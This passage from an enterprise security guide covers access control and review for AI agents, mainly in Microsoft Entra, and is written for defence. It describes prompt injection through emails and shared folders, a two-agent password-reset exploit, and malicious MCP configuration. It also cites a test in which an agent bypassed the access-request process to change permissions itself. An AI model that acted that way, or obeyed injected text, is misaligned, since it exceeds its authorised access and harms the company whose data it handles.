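Conditional access policies also don't apply when a blueprint requests a token to create an agent identity, or during the intermediate exchange that an agent identity uses to get its final token. Microsoft reasons that the exchange token can't access Microsoft Graph and that the final request must still satisfy the policies. That is sound for the exchange, but the first exemption lets someone who steals a blueprint's credential create new agents without meeting a policy. Conditional access is also inactive if the company uses Entra's security defaults, a ready-made set of basic protections.

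The names of the options also cause gaps. A policy for "all users" leaves out agents' user accounts, despite its name. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a clarification that this applies to any policy assigned to users, including one assigned through groups or directory roles. A policy for all agent identities also leaves out agents' user accounts. Delegated access isn't covered by policies for either agent identities or agents' user accounts. A company that writes one policy for "agents" has probably left two of the three patterns uncovered.

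Until 2026, a policy that covered all resources with a few exceptions wasn't enforced on some sign-ins that asked only for basic information about the user, a gap that may have gone unnoticed. Help Net Security's *Conditional Access enforcement change coming to Microsoft Entra* gave 27 March as the start date for the fix, but Microsoft's later documentation gives 15 June. Some applications may now ask for multi-factor authentication or a compliant device where they didn't before.

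### What Google, Okta and AWS provide

The other large providers make similar decisions at different points:

| | Rules for employees | Rules for an agent with no user | When the provider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | User, device, location and risk | Approved list and agent risk | When it issues or refreshes a token, and after certain events |
| Google | Context-Aware Access considers the user, device and location | Permissions on the agent's identity, and tokens bound to its certificate | When someone opens an application; for an agent, on each call |
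| Okta | Sign-in policies can require a managed device | Rules on an authorization server that depend on the client and the scopes it requests | When it issues a token |
| AWS | Conditions in access policies; a separate product, Verified Access, can consider the device | Conditions in access policies, such as the network the call comes from | On each call to an AWS service |

For the scheduled assistant, the last column shows the most useful difference. AWS can refuse a call from outside the company's network even if the credential is valid. Google's certificate-bound token also fails outside the agent's runtime. Entra's policies for agent identities can't consider the network, so someone who steals a working credential for the assistant can use it unless Entra has already flagged the agent as risky.

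Okta's rules can limit which scopes a client may receive. Microsoft's conditional access does not do this, but it can apply one rule to every agent in the directory. None of the four can apply its rules to an API key that an outside vendor issues.

### Policies for the two versions of the assistant

The company needs separate policies for employees and agents. Most of the policies below follow Microsoft's recommendations, and the block on device code sign-in follows Huntress's advice. Three policies go further than Microsoft's examples by restricting the scheduled assistant to the services it needs, blocking agent identities at medium risk as well as high, and blocking all agents' user accounts.

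| Policy | Covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for every service | All users | Require it |
| Compliant device for the assistant and the database | Employees who use them | Require it |
| Device code sign-in | All users, except developers who need it | Block |
| Registering a new device | All users | Require multi-factor authentication |
| Risky sign-ins and risky users | All users | Require a further check or a password change |
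| Agents that the company hasn't approved | All agent identities except the scheduled assistant | Block |
| Services the scheduled assistant doesn't need | The scheduled assistant | Block |
| Agent risk of medium or high | All agent identities, including the scheduled assistant | Block |
| Agents' user accounts | All of them, since the company has none | Block |

The approved list should name the assistant's own identity. Entra also lets an administrator exempt a whole blueprint, but that exemption extends to every agent later created from it. Someone who stole the blueprint's credential could create a new agent that would already be exempt.

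Microsoft's example policy for agent identities blocks an agent only when its risk is high. A lower threshold is reasonable for the scheduled assistant, because a false alarm would only delay a summary. An agent that answers customers all day might need the higher threshold.

The employee policies should leave out the company's emergency accounts, which administrators use when a mistaken policy has locked everyone out. Each policy should then start in report-only mode, in which Entra records what the policy would have done without enforcing it:

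1. The administrator creates the policies in report-only mode.
2. The administrator reviews the sign-in logs. The scheduled assistant appears under service principal sign-ins, and the on-request assistant's token exchanges appear under non-interactive user sign-ins.
3. If a policy would have blocked legitimate work, the administrator corrects it and keeps watching.
4. The administrator turns on enforcement and checks that Entra refuses a test agent that isn't on the approved list.

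The scheduled assistant runs once a week, so one week in report-only mode records a single run. Four weeks would record four and probably include a month-end, when the summary may need different data. The block on agents' user accounts can start much sooner, since the log should contain no such accounts.

The chat service still accepts its own token from anyone who has it, but the company keeps that token in a broker. If the broker is registered in Entra and the scheduled assistant authenticates to it with its agent identity, the approved list and the risk policy apply to that request. Blocking the assistant in Entra then stops it from getting new tokens for the broker, and its posts to the chat channel end when its last broker token expires.

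## How to review an agent's connections

Conditional access can block an agent that the company hasn't approved, but someone still has to decide which agents to approve and notice when an approved agent gains permissions or tools, or stops being useful. A review covers these decisions before approval, while the agent is in use, and at removal. The company needs a few controls in place before the first request arrives.

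### Limits on what employees may approve

Administrators can prevent approvals as broad as the one behind the Vercel breach. In Microsoft Entra, they can stop employees from approving applications, or let employees approve only low-risk permissions for applications from verified publishers and send other requests to a reviewer. Google Workspace lets administrators trust, limit or block individual applications. OpenAI and Anthropic let administrators of their business plans choose which connectors employees can use in ChatGPT and Claude. These settings vary by plan and change often, so a reviewer should check them in the admin console.

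A limit on an agent's access works best at the service that holds the data. If a company blocks the drive connector in ChatGPT, an employee can still connect the drive to another assistant, but a block in the drive's own settings covers every assistant.

Employees who can't connect an agent properly may give it a password or an API key, which is worse. Itamar Apelblat of Token Security recommends in Help Net Security that companies provide approved connections that use delegated access by default. This helps only if approval is quick, since an employee who waits three weeks for an answer will probably connect the agent another way.

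An administrator's approval can also be too broad, because it may cover everyone in the company. If only the 12 people in sales asked for the on-request assistant, approving it once could still give it access to 500 people's files. The administrator should approve it only for those 12 people.

### An inventory with named owners

A developer can create, change or delete an agent inside a business application without any record in the company's central identity system, as Pankit Desai of the security firm Sequretek points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*. A reviewer therefore needs an inventory that lists, for each agent:

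- its task, the model it runs on and the people who can use it;
- each credential, where it is stored and when it expires;
- the permissions behind each credential, and when the agent last used them;
- the people responsible for it.

This information is spread across several systems. For the scheduled assistant, Entra lists the agent identity, the drive's vendor has the trust record, and the broker holds the chat token. Token Security found that 81% of the agents companies run in the cloud use self-managed frameworks, so a cloud platform's own list of agents would probably miss most of them. The figure comes from a vendor, but platform lists have this gap wherever developers build their own agents.

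Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between two roles. The sponsor is accountable for the business side and decides when the company no longer needs the agent, whether to extend its access, and whether to suspend it during an incident. The owner handles technical operations and responds to incidents. Entra requires every agent identity and blueprint to have a sponsor, which can be a person or a supported group. A company can set up a workflow that alerts the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. Without that workflow, the directory may still list a sponsor who has left.

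The company can also connect the inventory to its conditional access policies. Entra lets administrators attach labels such as "new", "in review" or "approved by finance" to agent identities, and policies can use those labels. If a policy blocks every agent without an approval label, a new agent gets no access until someone has reviewed it.

### Expiry dates and recertification

In periodic recertification, someone confirms at set intervals that an agent still needs each permission. Entra supports this through access packages, which bundle permissions with an approver, an expiry date and a review schedule. When a package is about to expire, the sponsor has to decide whether to extend it.

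Permissions that an administrator grants directly have none of these features. The scheduled assistant's read role on the customer database would last until somebody removed it. If the company can't put a permission in an access package, the owner needs a review date in a calendar and a reviewer who will ask about the permission.

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already covers this kind of review. Under AC-6(7), organisations review privileges at intervals they choose, confirm which are needed, and remove or reassign any that aren't. Under AC-2(3), they disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, or have been inactive for a set period. Both controls apply easily to agent identities, although they weren't written with language models in mind.

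The catalogue lets each organisation choose how often to review permissions. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random moment and the next review catches it, it stays in place for half the review interval on average, which is about six months with yearly reviews and six weeks with quarterly ones. Quarterly reviews are reasonable for agents that read customer data, and yearly ones may be enough for an agent that reads a public weather feed.

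The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, plans more specific guidance for agents in a practice guide with example implementations. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the public comments on its concept paper on agent identity. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that the centre received about 650 emailed responses, and that more respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them. Because respondents chose to comment, the responses are better evidence of what the field wants than of what companies do.

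### Before approval

The reviewer should start by describing the task precisely. Apelblat argues that a purpose such as "help the sales team" is too vague to secure, and that the description should specify which systems the agent may touch, what kinds of action it may take, what triggers them, and what happens when a request falls outside those limits. For the scheduled assistant, it could read: "Every Monday, read the past week's account changes and the files in one folder, and post one summary to the sales channel. If anything else is needed, stop and tell the owner."

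The other answers can then be checked against that description:

| What to establish | A good answer | A reason to refuse or ask for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A sponsor and an owner, each with a deputy | Only the developer who built it |
| Who can use the agent | Named employees, after they sign in | Anyone who has the link |
| Whose identity it uses | The signed-in user's, or one that belongs to this agent alone | An administrator's account, or an identity that several agents share |
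| What each permission is for | Every permission matches a part of the task | "We may need it later" |
| How sensitive the data is | The people who see the output may also see the data behind it | The output goes to people who can't open the source |
| Where the other party keeps tokens | In a separate store, away from the client secret, with a clear promise to report theft | The vendor can't say |
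| How access ends | A named person can revoke it, and knows how long the last token will work | "Delete the app" |

Reviewers can easily overlook who can use the agent. Microsoft warns that someone who finds an agent with no sign-in requirement, perhaps through a leaked link, can reach its data and tools using the agent's existing permissions, without credentials of their own.

To check permissions, the reviewer compares the operations each scope allows with those the task needs, as in the earlier calculation of excess privilege. A written task description can't replace that comparison, because an agent may act outside it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped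 the request and tried to change the permissions directly. This is one anecdote from a product test, but it shows why the credential itself shouldn't allow an action the agent isn't meant to take.

A local MCP server needs an extra check because it may have direct access to the user's files. Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker could put a malicious startup command in the server's configuration. The reviewer should read that command, find out who publishes the server, and pin the version so that an update can't change the program without another review.

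Before approving the connection, the owner should also test it with the agent's real credential on dummy data. The agent should be able to read a dummy record but not delete it. If the deletion works, the permission list was wrong or someone misread it.

### While the agent is in use

The most reliable record of an agent's actions is the log kept by the service that received its requests. An agent's own report may be wrong, and an injected instruction could change it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, recommends keeping logs out of the agent's reach and treating the agent's report as a claim rather than evidence.

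The piece also gives a reason to keep logs for a long time. It describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one that involved Gemini. These agents were in training or evaluation, so the delays may not be typical of an office assistant. But a company that keeps logs for 30 days would have lost the evidence in all three cases, and one that keeps them for 90 days would have lost it in the third.

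Reading logs isn't enough, because some changes happen without any unusual activity. The owner of the scheduled assistant should compare four things with the approved record every month:

- **Permissions.** Scopes that a user added during step-up authorization may still be there, and an agent identity may have inherited new permissions from its blueprint.
- **Tools.** An MCP server can add a tool or change what an existing one does while the scopes stay the same. The owner can save the tool list at approval and compare it with the current one.
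- **Model and instructions.** A new model may use the same tools in ways nobody tested.
- **Audience.** Someone may have added people to the chat channel who weren't allowed to see the data.

The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, calls part of this problem "identity drift." The term describes an agent whose capabilities evolve while its trust and authorization levels stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

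### Grants that nobody uses or monitors

Token Security found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still held live credentials, which is the strongest argument for looking for unused access grants. Apelblat says that companies treat these chatbots as disposable experiments, and that business users often create them outside the normal access review. The figure comes from a vendor, and some of the chatbots may have been only a few days old. Still, removing an agent that has never been used breaks nothing, so even a much lower percentage would justify a regular clean-up.

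The owner should choose the cut-off for inactivity carefully, because a 30-day review would show about four runs of the weekly assistant and perhaps none of an agent that prepares quarterly accounts. The company could suspend agents after 90 days without use and ask the sponsor before deleting them. It should also investigate an agent that suddenly becomes active after months of silence, because someone may be using stolen credentials.

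In an article for The Hacker News, Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, reports that 80% of security leaders consider unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor grants at scale. Another 33% monitor them by hand, for example with spreadsheets.

If the 33% is a share of all organisations, 22% have something better than a manual process. If it is a share of the remaining 55%, as the wording also allows, about 37% do. The article doesn't include the number of organisations or how Material Security chose them. It also gives phishing as the probable cause of the Drift token theft, although Salesloft traced the theft to its own systems. The survey suggests that monitoring is often weak, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. A company can learn more by counting its own grants and checking how many have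 a named owner.

Material Security's advice on how to respond is sensible even without its product. A company should immediately revoke an unknown application that has broad permissions and behaves strangely, but have a person look at mild anomalies in a system the business depends on. The owner of the weekly assistant can suspend it before investigating.

### Removing a connection

Disabling an agent is the right response in an emergency, but Microsoft notes that a disabled agent identity keeps its roles, group memberships and grants, even though it can't get new tokens. If an administrator re-enables it by mistake, or an intruder does so on purpose, it regains every permission without a new approval. Re-enabling a disabled blueprint also makes it possible to create agents from it again.

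For the scheduled assistant, a complete removal would go like this:

1. The owner stops the schedule and disables the agent identity.
2. An administrator removes its role on the database and the trust record at the drive's vendor.
3. The broker's administrator deletes the assistant's rule and cancels the chat token at the chat service, if nothing else uses it.
4. The owner waits until the last access token must have expired.
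5. The owner runs a test from the assistant's own machine. The assistant should fail to get a new token, and the chat service should refuse the old one.
6. An administrator deletes the agent identity, then its blueprint and managed identity if no other agent needs them.
7. The owner records the date and the test results in the inventory.

In step 5, the owner should look for a 401, because a 403 means the service refused only that operation, and others may still work. The owner should also run the test from a place where the credential used to work. If the owner tries it from home and the service accepts calls only from the company's network, the refusal doesn't show whether the credential still works.

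An employee's departure should trigger the same process for the grants she approved. It should also trigger a search for agents she sponsors, because those may keep running for the rest of the team and need a new sponsor.

### Connections that are risky only together

Suppose an employee connects an assistant to the customer support mailbox in March, with permission to read but not send. In June, she connects it to a chat channel that includes outside guests, with permission to post but not read. Each request looks modest because neither connection alone lets the assistant leak confidential messages. Together, they let a customer's email steer the assistant into posting other customers' messages where the guests can read them.

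Neither approval page would warn her, because each covers only one service. If different administrators run the mailbox and the chat service, neither sees the combination. A reviewer therefore has to check all of an agent's connections each time someone adds one.

Checking every pair gets tedious, since an agent with four connections has six pairs and an agent with ten has 45. It is easier to mark each connection for three properties: whether it provides confidential data, provides text that outsiders can write, or can send information outside the company. Security writers call the combination of all three in one agent the "lethal trifecta". Claw Times describes a workflow that separates read-only agents from those that can write, so that no agent has all three.

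The separation can fail if the agents pass text to each other. Suppose one agent reads emails from strangers and saves notes to the shared folder, and the scheduled assistant reads that folder on Monday. An instruction in an email can then reach the assistant, even though the assistant has no access to any mailbox. The company could have the first agent save only fixed fields, such as a date and a category, instead of free text.

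Permissions can also combine unsafely when one agent passes requests to another. Apelblat describes a support system in which one agent reads incoming tickets and another can reset passwords. A stranger submits a ticket asking to reset an administrator's account. The first agent extracts the account number and passes on the request, and the second trusts it because it came from an internal system. Nothing checks whether the sender has any right to that account. Each agent works as designed, so a review of either one alone could miss the problem. The fix is for the password service itself to tie the request to a verified customer.

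### Approval fatigue

A company that tries to avoid these problems by having a person approve every action risks what NIST calls consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. NIST doesn't say how often this happens, and the rate can't be calculated from the EvilTokens victim count because that count leaves out the people who read the page and stopped.

At the approval rates in MiniScope's tests, an employee who gives her assistant 50 requests a day would see between 9 and 30 approval prompts. If she reads only one prompt in ten, a malicious one has a 90% chance of going unnoticed.

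MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that a server could use it to ask for the user's password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, so a reviewer has reason to refuse any connection that asks for a password this way.

Several remedies reduce the number of prompts or make each one more useful:

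- **Ask only about high-impact actions.** *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the authorization software company Permit.io, reports that the US National Security Agency's guidance lists system resets, outbound network traffic, and the deletion of critical records or logs. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* adds that designers and operators should decide where approval is necessary, and never leave that choice to the agent.
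- **Approve a plan in advance.** NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions before the agent starts.
- **Tie an approval to one action.** In the Biometric Update opinion piece, an employee's approval records the agent, her account, the dashboard she wants to see and the single request she allows. The approval expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new one.

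A flight plan works well when the steps are predictable. The scheduled assistant effectively has one already, because an administrator approved its three services and one channel before it ran. A plan works less well for open-ended requests, where the agent learns what it needs along the way. Reviewers may also give a 30-step plan no more attention than they would give 30 prompts. Single-action approvals are more precise but require more prompts, so they suit rare actions, such as giving someone access to a system.

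A person must also give the approval, because an agent that controls the employee's signed-in browser may be able to click the approve button itself. The opinion piece suggests a passkey tap or a face check for higher-risk actions, and the identity company iProov has released software for this purpose. These methods show that the employee was present, but not that she read the request, so they work best when requests are rare.

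### A review record for the scheduled assistant

The developer has asked the company to approve the scheduled assistant. The record below shows what a reviewer might write, with the details invented to fit the example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Every Monday, summarise the past week's account changes for the sales team |
| Sponsor and owner | The head of sales; the engineer who maintains the assistant. Each has a deputy |
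| Identity | Its own agent identity and blueprint, with a managed identity as the credential |
| Who can use it | Nobody directly; only the owner can start an extra run |
| Data | Customer names and account changes, which everyone in the sales channel may see |
| Logs | The database, drive, broker and chat logs, kept for 180 days |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval, unless the sponsor renews it |
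| Overall decision | Approved with the changes below |

The reviewer then decides on each request separately:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole customer table | Approve only the columns that the summary uses | The summary doesn't need phone numbers or the comment field, and customers write the comments |
| Read the whole shared drive | Approve one folder of 20 files | The task uses none of the other 9,980 files |
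| Save a copy of the summary to the drive | Refuse | The channel already keeps a copy, and this would add write access |
| Use the chat token directly | Refuse; allow one channel through the broker | The token works in all 50 channels, and the chat service offers nothing narrower |
| Use an API key for the language model | Refuse; use the company's cloud | The assistant's own identity works there, so it needs no stored key |
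| Keep the developer's database key as a backup | Refuse; revoke it before the first run | The key would work outside every policy that applies to the assistant |

The reviewer also looks at the connections together. The database provides confidential data, and the folder could contain text from outsiders even after the comment field is removed. The assistant still can't send information outside the company, because its only channel has no guests. The approval depends on that, so the reviewer adds two conditions: only the sales team can add files to the folder, and the channel's administrator can't invite a guest until the owner has suspended the assistant.

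The sponsor should review the connections before the 90 days end if the assistant requests a new permission, changes its model, gets a 403 error or starts reading from a new source, or if the drive or chat vendor reports a breach.

The on-request assistant needs its own record because it acts with each employee's permissions. The reviewer approves it for the 12 people in sales, with read access to the drive and the database on compliant laptops. The assistant can post to the sales channel only after the employee has seen the message. The reviewer refuses the developer's request to let the assistant send email, because it reads files from customers and nobody in sales has asked for it to send email.
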